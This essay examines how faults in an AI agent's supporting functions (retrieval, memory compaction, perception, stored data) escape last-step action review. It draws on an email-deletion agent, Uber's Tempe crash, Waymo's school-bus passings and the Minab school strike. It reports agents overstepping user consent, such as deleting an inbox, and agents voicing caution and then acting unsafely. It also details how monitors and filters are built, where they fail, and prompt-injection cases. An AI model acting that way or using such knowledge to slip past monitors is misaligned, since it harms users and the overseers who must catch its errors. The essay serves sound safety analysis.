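# Oversight blind spots in the supporting functions that shape an AI system's consequential actions

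## How supporting functions settle an action before it is reviewed

Oversight of an AI system means that people or other programs check what the system does and can stop it. Much of this checking happens at the moment of action, as when a person approves a command before it runs, a filter blocks a payment, or a tester looks at whether the finished job did any damage. By then, other parts of the system have read the input, looked up records, retrieved earlier instructions and drawn up a plan. An error in any of these steps can look like a sound basis for acting by the time it reaches the final step. An oversight blind spot is an error of this kind that determines what the system does but that a review of the action cannot detect.

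A supporting function is a part of a system that supplies or transforms what an action depends on but does not carry out the action. The main ones are perception, stored data, retrieval, memory and planning. A consequential action is one that is costly or impossible to undo, such as a strike, a deletion, a refusal of credit or a driving manoeuvre. Action review is a last-step check by a person or program on a proposed or completed action. An upstream fault is an error in a supporting function that the system passes on to the action.

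### One inbox, from request to deletion

Sorting email is a humble example but a well-documented one, since Google publishes what its mail service hands to a program at each step. Suppose a user asks an agent to clear out old newsletters and to keep anything about the sale of a house. (An agent is a language model that works towards a goal over many steps by calling tools, and a tool is any piece of software the model can set running, such as a mail search.)

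Surveys divide what happens next in different ways. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) lists eight stages: perception, retrieval, reasoning, planning, action selection, execution, observation of the result and reflection on it. It places memory outside this loop because memory persists from one turn to the next. *From Thinker to Society* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses four components: perception, a core that reasons and plans, memory, and action.

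Perception turns raw input, first the request and later the messages, into a working representation of the task. The agent has to turn "old" into a cutoff date and "newsletter" into a feature that a program can search for. If it chooses six months when the user meant five years, every later step uses the wrong cutoff.

The mailbox is stored data that people or programs wrote before the task began. It includes labels as well as messages. Perhaps the estate agent now handling the sale sent only a monthly bulletin in 2019, so the user set up a filter that year that still files everything from the firm under "newsletters".

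Retrieval determines which stored data the model reads. Gmail's list command returns 100 messages by default and at most 500 per request, and each entry contains only a message ID and a thread ID, according to Google's *Method* entry for the command. Google's tools for agents return more. According to Google's *MCP Reference*, a search returns the sender, the subject and a snippet of the body, and the agent must make a second call to get the full text. An agent that skips the second call has only the sender, subject and snippet to sort a message by, and it cannot consider a message that the search did not return.

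Memory carries information from one step or session to the next. A language model can take into account only a limited amount of text at once, its context window, and a large mailbox will fill it. The harness, the code that assembles the model's prompt, runs its tools and stores its memory, then replaces the long history with a shorter summary so that the agent can continue. Engineers call this compaction. The summary may keep "delete old newsletters" but lose "keep anything about the house". Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, describe safety instructions disappearing this way without an attacker, and this is how an agent running on the open-source program OpenClaw came to delete its user's inbox.

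Planning breaks the goal into smaller, ordered tasks, in this case collecting the message identifiers, deleting the messages in batches, and reporting the total. During planning, the agent decides whether to show the user a list first and whether to move the messages to the trash or delete them permanently.

The final output is a one-line command for permanent deletion. It contains the user's address and a message identifier, and its body must be empty. Google's *Method* entry for the command warns that the operation "cannot be undone" and recommends using the trash instead. A reviewer who sees only that line learns that a message is about to be deleted, but can't tell whether it is a bulletin about kitchen tiles or the buyer's signed offer.

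Xu (2026), in *AI Agent Systems*, writes the loop as a short series of formulas. The agent collects an observation *o* from the environment and uses it to retrieve a memory *m*. A policy conditioned on *o* and *m* then proposes an action *a*. A validation step checks *a*, and the tool runs. The true state of the mailbox affects the proposal only through *o* and *m*. If both are wrong but consistent with each other, the agent will propose an action that is sensible for the mailbox they describe rather than the real one.

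### What the reviewer receives

Action review comes in four usual forms, which differ a good deal in the evidence they supply.

The simplest way to review an action is to ask a person to approve it. Google advises people who connect agents to Gmail to review every action carefully, and Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes a browser agent that tries to pause for permission before it completes a purchase or sends a message. The person typically has the text of the proposed action and their memory of the task to go on, and they use this information poorly. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers complete a coding session in which one permission request showed a clearly dangerous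 command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in the session and about 5% when it appeared after fifty or more requests.

That is a very poor result, even though the testers were working on code that was not theirs and Anthropic was making the case for its own automated replacement for human approval, which blocked 89% of the same commands. But the result concerns attention, because the danger was visible on the screen. When the fault is upstream, even a fully attentive reviewer might approve the action, because nothing on the screen is wrong.

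Automated filters replace the human reviewer with a program, often a second language model. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a filter that receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The engineers remove the agent's own prose so that a persuasive rationalisation cannot sway the filter's decision, and the results of tool calls because these can carry hostile instructions. They acknowledge that if the agent proposes to cancel job "abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the filter cannot tell whether the agent looked the identifier up or made it up. The critic model in Chrome receives only metadata about each proposed action, for much the same reason, and Parker concedes that it has less context.

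OpenAI chose differently for its coding agent, Codex. The reviewer in *Auto-review* gets the exact request and a compact transcript that includes relevant tool outputs, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can run read-only checks to fill in missing context, but rarely does. It examines an action only when the agent requests to cross the boundary of its sandbox, the restricted area in which the agent may work freely.

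Giving a reviewer more information can make it less effective. When Anthropic added the agent's messages and the tool results to what its filter saw, the filter got worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. The engineers suspect that a longer transcript is harder to read and lets the agent's own framing influence the decision more.

Monitors follow a run as it happens or later read its trace, which records the prompts, reasoning, tool calls and results. They have the richest evidence, but the supporting functions produced nearly all of it. For example, a trace shows what a search returned but not what it should have returned.

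Tests of final results are common in research. Of the 40 agent safety benchmarks that Li and colleagues catalogued, 26 score either a particular action or the outcome of a task. *AgentS4D* (2026) warns that checking only the finished deliverable may miss unsafe steps along the way. Such tests have one great advantage over checks in ordinary use, because the tester sets up the environment and knows what the correct result is. In a test that uses a mailbox, for example, the tester knows which messages should survive, but nobody has a list of those messages for a real mailbox.

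### The information argument

A reviewer's verdict depends on the evidence. If a supporting function works in one case and fails in another, but the evidence is identical, the reviewer must approve both actions or block both. A reviewer who decides at random is equally likely to block either action. In cases like these, the share of faulty actions a reviewer stops can be no higher than the share of good actions they stop, however intelligent or diligent they are.

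Control engineers have a precise version of this called diagnosability. Under the definition in *Distributed Analysis for Diagnosability in Concurrent Systems* (2015), a fault is diagnosable if an observer can detect it within a finite delay from the record of observable events. It is not diagnosable if two endless runs of the system produce the same record and only one of them contains the fault. In *A Note on Fault Diagnosis Algorithms* (2010), a system is not diagnosable if, however long the observer waits after the fault, some faulty run still matches some faultless one. Even a finite delay may be too long for an inbox, because a user who looks for the signed offer a month later will detect the fault only after the message is gone.

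In *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) describes a diamond in a vault and a machine-learning system that predicts what the vault's cameras will show. The system can make the same prediction whether the diamond will stay in place or someone will tamper with the cameras to make it look that way.

The argument holds only if the evidence is identical, and real evidence seldom is. A wrong date range may produce a request to delete 4,000 messages where the user expected fifty, and an attentive reviewer will ask why. Another solution is an independent check, which uses information the suspect function did not produce. For the inbox, a program could fetch each message again just before deletion and compare its full text with the user's original request, stored where compaction does not touch it. Having a second model reread the agent's summary would not be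 an independent check, however capable that model is.

Anthropic has since moved its filter in this direction. The filter now receives the current state of the code repository before a command that could discard unsaved work, and it learns whether the destination is public, private or trusted before the agent publishes code. Anthropic made changes of this sort after Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the filter with synthetic cases, and the miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic also added new data-handling rules at the same time, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the extra facts alone. These checks also run at the last step. An independent check need not come early, although in many systems outside information is easiest to get in the early stages.

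### A worked example

How much this matters depends on quantities that are hard to measure, so the figures below are invented, only to show the arithmetic. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 960 are right. Twenty are wrong because of a fault at the last step, where the agent had the correct message but chose to delete it permanently when the user had asked to move it to the trash. Another 20 are wrong because of an upstream fault. Action review catches 90% of the last-step faults and 10% of the upstream ones.

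| | Last-step faults | Upstream faults | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong actions | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Action review catches | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Action review misses | 2 | 18 | 20 |
| Misses after adding an independent check | 2 | 4 | 6 |

Review misses half of the wrong actions, but a developer who tested it only on last-step faults would correctly measure a 90% catch rate. An independent check that catches 80% of upstream faults would leave four of the 20 upstream faults undetected. Even if action review caught none of those four, total misses would fall from 20 to 6.

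The 10% must represent upstream faults that leave some mark on the evidence. If they left none, a reviewer could stop a tenth of them only by also stopping a tenth of the good actions, 96 out of 960, which no one would accept. By comparison, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's reviewer approves around 99% of the requests that reach it.

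The result also depends on how many of the faults are upstream. If only two of the 40 had been, action review would have caught about 86% of the total, and the independent check would have caught one or two more. The check could also stop good actions. If it wrongly stopped 2% of them, the user would face about 19 needless interruptions for the 14 extra catches in the table. That might be worthwhile for permanent deletions but not for moving messages between folders.

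### The case for reviewing the action

Defenders of action review can accept all of this and still think the last step is the right one to review. Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous: excess initiative, an honest mistake, hostile instructions planted in something it reads, and a goal of its own. Blocking the action is the remedy for all four. If an agent reads a file containing an instruction to send the user's passwords to an outside address, and then tries to send them, the filter never receives the file. It doesn't need the file, because sending passwords to a stranger is wrong whatever led up to it.

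Planted instructions, which security researchers call prompt injection, are an upstream fault because they enter through what the agent retrieves or perceives, but a reviewer can still catch them. Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's reviewer stopped 99.3% of synthetic injection cases involving remote code execution, the theft of secrets or uploads to outside services. It stopped 90.3% of cases in which the agent overstepped without any attacker.

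A firm block can do better still, because it requires no judgement about the particular case. The Gmail tools that Google lists for agents include no command for permanent deletion, so an agent confined to them can do nothing worse to a message than label it as trash, however badly its memory or planning has gone wrong. Earlier signals can also be misleading. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) reports experiments in which agents at first voiced refusal or caution but later carried out unsafe actions, so a reviewer who had read only the early statements would have been reassured. The paper concludes that evaluation should rest on executed behaviour and that enforcement should be independent of the model.

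An overseer who checks whatever precedes an action has no natural place to stop, because every cause has an earlier one. The wrong label came from a filter, the filter came from a habit the user had in 2019, and the habit came from the estate agent's old marketing. Each of these causes, however, can do harm only through the action. Checking also uses resources, as Shahriar and colleagues find that stronger protection consistently requires more time and computation.

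This argument is persuasive when the harm is visible in the action itself. It is weaker when the same command is right for one identifier and disastrous for another. Google avoids this problem for email by omitting permanent deletion, which is probably the right policy and has only the minor drawback of a fuller trash folder. But it works because there is a harmless alternative, which many consequential actions lack. Blocking a refusal of credit means granting the credit, and not braking a car is itself a driving manoeuvre. In those cases, somebody has to know whether the facts behind the action are true.

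### Three claims to test

The thesis that action review overlooks faults in supporting functions contains three claims, and any of them could fail while the others hold.

The claim that upstream faults settle actions can be tested by correcting the suspect function's output, leaving everything else alone, and seeing whether the action changes. Zhang and colleagues overstate the link when they write that faulty cognition "inevitably" leads to deviations in execution. On WASP, a security test for web agents, attacks got partway in up to 85.7% of cases but achieved their goal in only 16.7%, according to figures collected by Shahriar and colleagues. Something usually stopped the fault from producing the action the attacker wanted, but it may not have been a reliable safeguard. Li and colleagues note that WASP's creators called the situation "security by incompetence", since the agents often weren't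 capable enough to finish the attacker's task.

The next claim is that action review misses these faults. The injection results show that review can catch them when they end in a glaring action, so a fair test has to report catch rates separately for upstream and last-step faults and record what the reviewer actually received. A miss alone is weak evidence for the claim, because the reviewer may have had the information it needed and judged it badly. Anthropic's filter let through 17% of a small set of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped. In most of the misses that the engineers examined, the filter correctly identified the danger but misread the user's consent, taking a request to "clean up" a piece of work as permission to overwrite its history. Those misses call for a better reviewer and don't show whether supporting functions were at fault.

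The last claim is that earlier checks would catch upstream faults without being too burdensome. Shahriar and colleagues find that most published defences act before the model computes anything, and fewer monitor it afterwards. But most of that work targets injection, where there is hostile text to find, and an out-of-date label or a summary with a missing sentence contains none. People may be more useful at the planning stage than at the last step. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they are shown and only 3% of individual permission requests, though a user can reject a plan for being clumsy as easily as for being dangerous.

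Xu suggests adding extra verification where an action is hard to reverse, which considerably reduces the burden of checking. Hindsight is the greater difficulty, because after an accident someone can always name the check that would have caught the fault. A fair estimate of the burden has to include the other checks that would have looked just as sensible the day before, and the good actions they would have delayed or stopped.

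## Perception: the Uber crash in Tempe and the Waymo school-bus case in Austin

Self-driving cars continuously record how their software classifies each nearby object, so investigators can often find where an error arose and trace its effect on the car's braking. This makes road accidents good evidence on the first of the three claims, that upstream faults determine a system's actions. The most thoroughly documented case is the death of a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but has no power to regulate, completed its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), twenty months later.

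### Five and a half seconds in Tempe

Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was testing its own driving system in a modified Volvo XC90. Just before 10 p.m., the car was heading north at about 45 mph, the speed limit, with one employee in the driver's seat to supervise. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road, some distance from the nearest crosswalk. The car hit her at 39 mph, and she died at the scene.

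Uber's software detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It then classified each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other", and used that class to predict where the object would go. The software assigned a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of driving along that lane, but it assigned no goal to an object classified as "other" and treated it as standing still. It also used the object's earlier positions to refine the prediction, but whenever the class changed, it ignored those positions and started again as if the object had just appeared.

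The software also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still predict from their movement that they would cross, but only while it kept classifying them as pedestrians, and it never classified this woman as one.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still | None |
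| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and the lane to the left | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Emergency recognised, braking held back |
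| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Alarm sounds, plan to slow gently |
| 0.02 | | | Operator takes the wheel |

The sensors detected the woman from about 350 feet away, and the system tracked her until the impact. Her path over four seconds of walking clearly crossed the road, but the software discarded that path each time it changed its classification of her. When a classification lasted long enough for a new path to form, the software assumed that a vehicle or a bicycle would stay in its lane.

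The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber defined an emergency as a situation requiring braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, about 0.7 g, or a very abrupt change in braking. In an emergency, the system was designed to withhold braking for one second, which Uber called action suppression, so that the software could verify the hazard or the operator could take over. Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently when it didn't need to. No alert sounded during that second. Afterwards, the car would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision entirely. It no longer could, so with 0.2 seconds left the system sounded an alarm and planned a gentle slowdown.

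A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that the one-second delay was not the decisive error. If the car had started braking within Uber's limits as soon as the software recognised the emergency, it would still have hit the woman at roughly 30 to 35 mph, because those limits let the braking build up only gradually. The software had already wasted more than four seconds before it recognised the emergency.

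The Volvo also had a factory-built emergency braking system with its own radar and camera. Uber had arranged for it to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brake module had no way to choose between competing commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system on, in 20 variations of the woman's movement. The brakes came on 1.4 seconds before impact, and the car avoided her in 17 variations and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result, and its simulation assumed ideal sensors. But Thatcham Research, a British testing centre, repeated the scenario on a closed course with a real car and a motorised dummy, and the car either missed the dummy or slowed substantially.

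This is a very clear example of an independent check. It acted at the last step, used information that did not come from Uber's perception software, and did not depend on a diagnosis of that software's errors.

### What the operator could have known

The operator was watching a television show on her phone. She looked down towards the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving. She last looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road and the driving system as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors.

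Even if the operator had been watching the road, she would not have learned about any of the software faults. The tablet beside her showed the route and the car's movement but not the software's classifications, so she could not have seen the software switch between "vehicle" and "other" or discard the movement history. Nothing signaled the one-second delay. She could have known only from training or documentation that Volvo's automatic emergency braking was off and that Uber's software did not account for jaywalking.

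The operator could have seen the pedestrian, though. Four nights after the crash, a police officer driving the same car down the same road reported seeing a colleague in similar dark clothing from 637 feet away. The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond. A reviewer is helpless when the evidence looks the same with and without the fault, but this operator had a view through the windscreen that did not depend on Uber's software. The crash is therefore strong evidence that an upstream fault can determine an action, but much weaker evidence that action review can't catch such a fault, because nobody was doing the review.

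Uber deserves some of the blame, because supervising its car was harder than driving it. A driver who sees someone in the road brakes. Uber expected its operators to intervene only when a collision was imminent, not whenever the software misjudged something. An operator therefore had only two to four seconds to work out whether the car was about to brake by itself. Until it was nearly too late, a car that was going to brake late looked just like one that was not going to brake at all.

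Reliable automation also makes people worse at supervising it. The NTSB cites decades of research showing that people detect failures less well when they are rare, and this operator had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. The testers who reviewed Claude Code's commands showed a similar decline within a single session. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two to one. A camera recorded the operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings.

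Uber's simulation of the crash gives some evidence that an earlier check could have changed the outcome. The company used its September 2018 software, which kept an object's history when its classification changed and allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk. In the simulation, the software recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, started braking more than four seconds before it, and avoided her. This proves little about the safety of the new software, because Uber had just spent six months studying this one crash, but it supports the view that the perception and prediction faults were what mattered.

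Hindsight is less of a problem here than usual, because Uber already trained its operators to handle jaywalkers. The operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers, and the training course used motorised dummies to prepare them. Uber's software, however, had no rule to anticipate jaywalkers. The company would not have needed unusual foresight to put one of those dummies in front of the car with the software driving.

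The drawbacks of the other repairs are harder to judge. Uber removed the one-second delay and reported no rise in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop. No one knows how often the car would have braked unnecessarily at 45 mph.

### School buses and a courteous car

Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis. In the autumn of 2025, the taxis started driving past school buses that had stopped with red lights flashing and a stop arm extended, which is dangerous and illegal under Texas law.

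The cars had detected the buses. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, they stopped or began to stop, then moved off too early. Waymo had long included features that keep its cars from blocking priority vehicles, such as buses. These features caused no such trouble until an August 2025 software release changed how the system predicted other road users' next actions. With the new predictions, the system could determine that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus, and the car would drive on to clear the way.

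The Tempe fault was different because Uber's software lacked something it needed. Waymo's existing feature still worked as designed, but a change in prediction gave it incorrect input. The feature would presumably have passed a test on its own with correct predictions.

The earliest known case was on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then carried on. Waymo's field monitoring picked it up, but the company did not connect it to the defect until later. In October NHTSA opened an investigation after an incident in Atlanta, noting that Waymo's system was covering about two million miles a week and that similar earlier incidents were likely. Waymo installed a fix between 5 and 17 November and filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. All of them already had the new software, so none had to go back to a garage. The company had traced 12 citations to the fault and knew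 of no collisions.

Austin's school district, Austin ISD, also counted violations, and in November it wrote to Waymo listing 19 since the start of the school year. Five happened after Waymo's letter of 5 November, which assured the district that updates were in place. In one of the five, a student was still in the road when the car went by. Some of those cars may not yet have had the fix, because the rollout lasted until 17 November. In an email on 24 November, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), NHTSA asked Waymo whether it had stopped operating at pick-up and drop-off times, as the district had requested. Waymo had not stopped. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the company believed its fixes were sufficient and would not suspend service.

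The violations continued anyway. Ekbatani (2026) reported in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* that the district had confirmed 24 by January. Waymo had tested its software on the district's own buses in December.

### The answer from Michigan

On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car was driving east on East Oltorf Street in Austin when it came to a school bus picking up children on the other side of the road. The NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes the events, drawing on video evidence. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then drove past the bus. The car sent a question to a person at a Waymo site in Novi, Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth vehicle passed before the person answered "No".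 The Waymo car then drove on while the stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind followed it.

This is remote assistance, not remote driving. The engineering standard that the NTSB relies on defines remote assistance as information or advice from a person elsewhere to a driverless vehicle. According to the trade magazine School Bus Fleet, Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, told a Senate hearing that the company uses remote operators when a car meets a situation it doesn't know how to handle. Assistants may also help after a crash. The NTSB reported that after a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica that same January, causing minor injuries, an assistant in Novi called the emergency services and later gave the car directions to move to the kerb.

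The NTSB's preliminary report on the Austin incident describes the order of events, marks the information as subject to change, and leaves the probable cause open. School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026), published two months after the incident, wrongly attributes a finding of human error to the NTSB. The report does not include what the assistant could see, how clear or delayed the picture was, how long the assistant had to answer, or the software's own estimate of whether the signals were active. We can't be sure that a "Yes" would have kept the car where it was, although that is the natural reading. If the assistant had a blurred image in which the bus's lights were between flashes, "human error" would be a poor description of what went wrong.

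The NTSB has since added an incident of 25 March to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus*. In November 2026 the regulator, NHTSA, opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles, to examine whether a recall had fixed the defect. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), which drew on Reuters reporting.

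Most incidents could have come after the fix even if the weekly rate had dropped sharply, because the fault was active for only about two months before the fix and the period after it was potentially much longer. Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). That is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that time, and violations that nobody caught would not have led to citations.

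The more basic problem is that no one can tell from a count of passed buses whether the November fix worked. The fix stopped the software from putting "don't block the bus" ahead of "stay put". On 12 January, however, the car seems to have gone because a person told it the signals were off. Both failures look the same to a bystander, and violations would have continued even if the fix fully corrected the fault it addressed. NHTSA evidently sees this, because its query will cover the causes of the later incidents as well as the adequacy of the remedy.

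Waymo has since issued further recalls. Rivers (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that on 30 November the company recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles because some had entered closed freeway lanes and some had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. The failure to stay stopped resembles the school-bus case, but for the reason just given, that resemblance is no evidence of a common cause.

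### The person as a check and the person as an input

Both companies could have said truthfully that a human was involved. The two humans were doing nearly opposite jobs.

The operator in Tempe was the last check. She could see the road herself and override the software by braking, but her inattention let through an error the software had already made. The assistant in Michigan served a supporting function, answering a factual query from the car, and the software used that answer as one premise in its driving decision. If the answer did cause the car to move, the original error was the assistant's, and the preliminary report mentions no later check that might have caught it.

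Adding a person to a system therefore does not necessarily add an independent check. The assistant was involved before the driving decision was made and may have seen only what the car transmitted. Officers who approve military targets may not provide an independent check either.

One possible remedy for Austin is to let an assistant's "No" release the car only if the car's own sensors do not show an extended stop arm. Otherwise, the car would wait or ask a second person. The sensors may not add much, since the car presumably asked because its software was unsure. But waiting too long behind a bus is a far less serious mistake than going too soon, which could kill a child. Waiting delays people by a minute or so and annoys them, though it could also block an ambulance, the sort of problem Waymo's courtesy features are meant to prevent. Staying still is therefore rarely too cautious when the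 car and the assistant disagree or either is in doubt.

### Judging a fleet by its crashes

Waymo's defenders reply, with good reason, that we should look at how many people the cars hurt. In December 2025 the company said its cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025). In January Peña said that no school-bus incident had involved a collision and that Waymo was confident its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026).

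This is action review on the scale of a whole fleet, and its strength is that it measures crashes, the outcome we care about. A crash count includes the effects of every fault in every component, even faults no inspector would have thought to look for, and it allows a comparison with human drivers. Human drivers also often pass school buses illegally. Five other vehicles drove past the same bus in Austin on 12 January, and a survey cited by School Bus Fleet put illegal school-bus passings in the US at about 39.3 million a year. If robotaxis prevent many injuries overall but do badly in a few rare situations, taking them off the road until every component passes inspection could hurt more people than it saves.

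Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, asks in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* how the bad behaviour got through Waymo's validation, how anyone is supposed to trust the next announced fix after two failed, and what would make a company stop operating while it sorts out a known problem. He also argues that if the failures were new in the autumn of 2025, the safety record from earlier miles was for different software.

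According to Waymo's recall report, the behaviour appeared only with the August release. Waymo's system had passed 100 million miles the month before, so crash data from those miles could not have revealed the fault.

The miles driven afterwards would not have helped much either. The release was in wide use from mid-September until the fix was complete in mid-November, or roughly 18 million miles at two million miles a week. The fault caused no recorded crashes over that distance, but zero crashes in a small number of passes by stopped buses is weak evidence. If a car passes 24 stopped buses without hitting anyone, the standard statistical bound (at 95% confidence) allows the chance of a collision to be as high as 12% each time. The true figure must be far lower, because at that rate human drivers would run over millions of children a year, but this inference rests on the record of human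 drivers rather than Waymo's.

Uber's test fleet shows how a crash record can fail to reveal a flaw in the software. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents in autonomous mode. Another vehicle hit the Uber car in 33 of them, and the Uber car struck something in only two, a bent bollard in one and a parked car in the other. The fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times. This record suggested that other drivers were mostly at fault, but throughout this period the software could not anticipate a person crossing in the middle of a block unless it first recognised them as a pedestrian.

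Koopman's argument also has weaknesses. He suggests that Waymo may commit school-bus violations at about ten times the rate of human drivers, but he describes this as a back-of-the-envelope estimate, and a much better one seems hard to make. Any comparison of rates will partly reflect how violations are detected. Austin's buses carry cameras that catch offenders automatically, while in Atlanta the reports depend on somebody happening to notice.

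Examining the process can also miss problems. Waymo reports that it successfully validated its November fix before deploying it, but a validation aimed at the courtesy feature could have been sound without covering errors by a remote assistant in Michigan. To catch those, an examiner would have had to treat remote assistance as one of the car's sources of information and test it like a camera, for instance by showing assistants a few hundred clips of buses and counting the wrong answers. Such a test would take little effort, but it is less clear that anyone would have thought of it in advance than that someone would have thought to test Uber's system on jaywalkers.

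The two kinds of evidence bear on different decisions, so I would not want to choose between them. Crash statistics are the better guide to whether Waymo should be allowed to run a taxi service, and the December figures suggest it should. They are close to useless for deciding whether last week's software release is safe around school buses, or whether cars should keep running at pick-up time while engineers look for a fault. The Austin school district asked only for a pause during pick-up and drop-off times. That would have cost Waymo some fares at two busy times of day, and it would not have required anyone to dispute the company's overall record.

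## Stored data: the strike on a school in Minab

Unlike a perception error, which lasts for seconds, an error in stored data can last for years because it does no harm until somebody acts on it. On 28 February 2026, the opening day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, at least one missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in the country's south-east. The school stood on land that was once part of a Revolutionary Guard naval base. Officials have told reporters that US databases still listed the school as a military site.

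There is no sign that the Pentagon has published its investigation, so most of what we know about the American side comes from anonymous officials, some of whom may have reason to deflect blame. Members of Congress say an initial version of the report existed by April, according to a CNN article in Egypt Independent. In May Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command (Centcom), said the inquiry was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). In October Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg story that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth were holding the report back until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. Hegseth said on 20 October that the investigation was continuing, according to *Хегсет* (2026), from the Russian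 state agency RIA Novosti.

A preliminary military inquiry found in March that the US was responsible for the strike, and Cooper later testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. President Trump has said he doesn't think the US was responsible.

Counts of the dead differ. The Washington Post, citing Iranian state media, reported at least 175 in an article that The Philadelphia Inquirer ran as *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026). The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), also citing state media, gave 168 children and 14 teachers, or 182 in all. Airwars, a London group that checks casualty reports against open sources, puts the total between 157 and 168. It has identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children aged 13 or younger, according to an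 Associated Press reconstruction, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*. The Airwars count is the best documented. The AP also reports that state media gave 168 as the total number of dead, so the figure of 182 may come from mistaking that total for the number of children. If the toll was about 175, the strike was the US military's largest civilian casualty incident since 1991, according to a senators' letter from Senator Schiff's office (2026).

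### How a school stayed on the target list

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) keeps a database of thousands of potential enemy sites. Each site has an identifying number and an agency responsible for keeping its entry up to date. One person familiar with the process told the Post that either the DIA or Centcom's intelligence staff was probably responsible for the Minab entry.

The site's entry was not updated as the site changed. Satellite images that the Post examined with outside experts show a wall between the school and the base from 2015, separate entrances by early 2016 and a play area by 2017. A 2018 image shows painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings, according to a Bloomberg investigation summarised in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter.

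In 2019 an analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not linked to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on a Los Angeles Times report. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the entry. A US official gave the AP a similar account.

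An early check therefore did take place, and the analyst got the right answer about seven years before the strike, but the finding never reached the record that other people would act on. This complicates the idea that checking supporting functions earlier would prevent accidents, because a correct result doesn't help if it stays in the wrong system.

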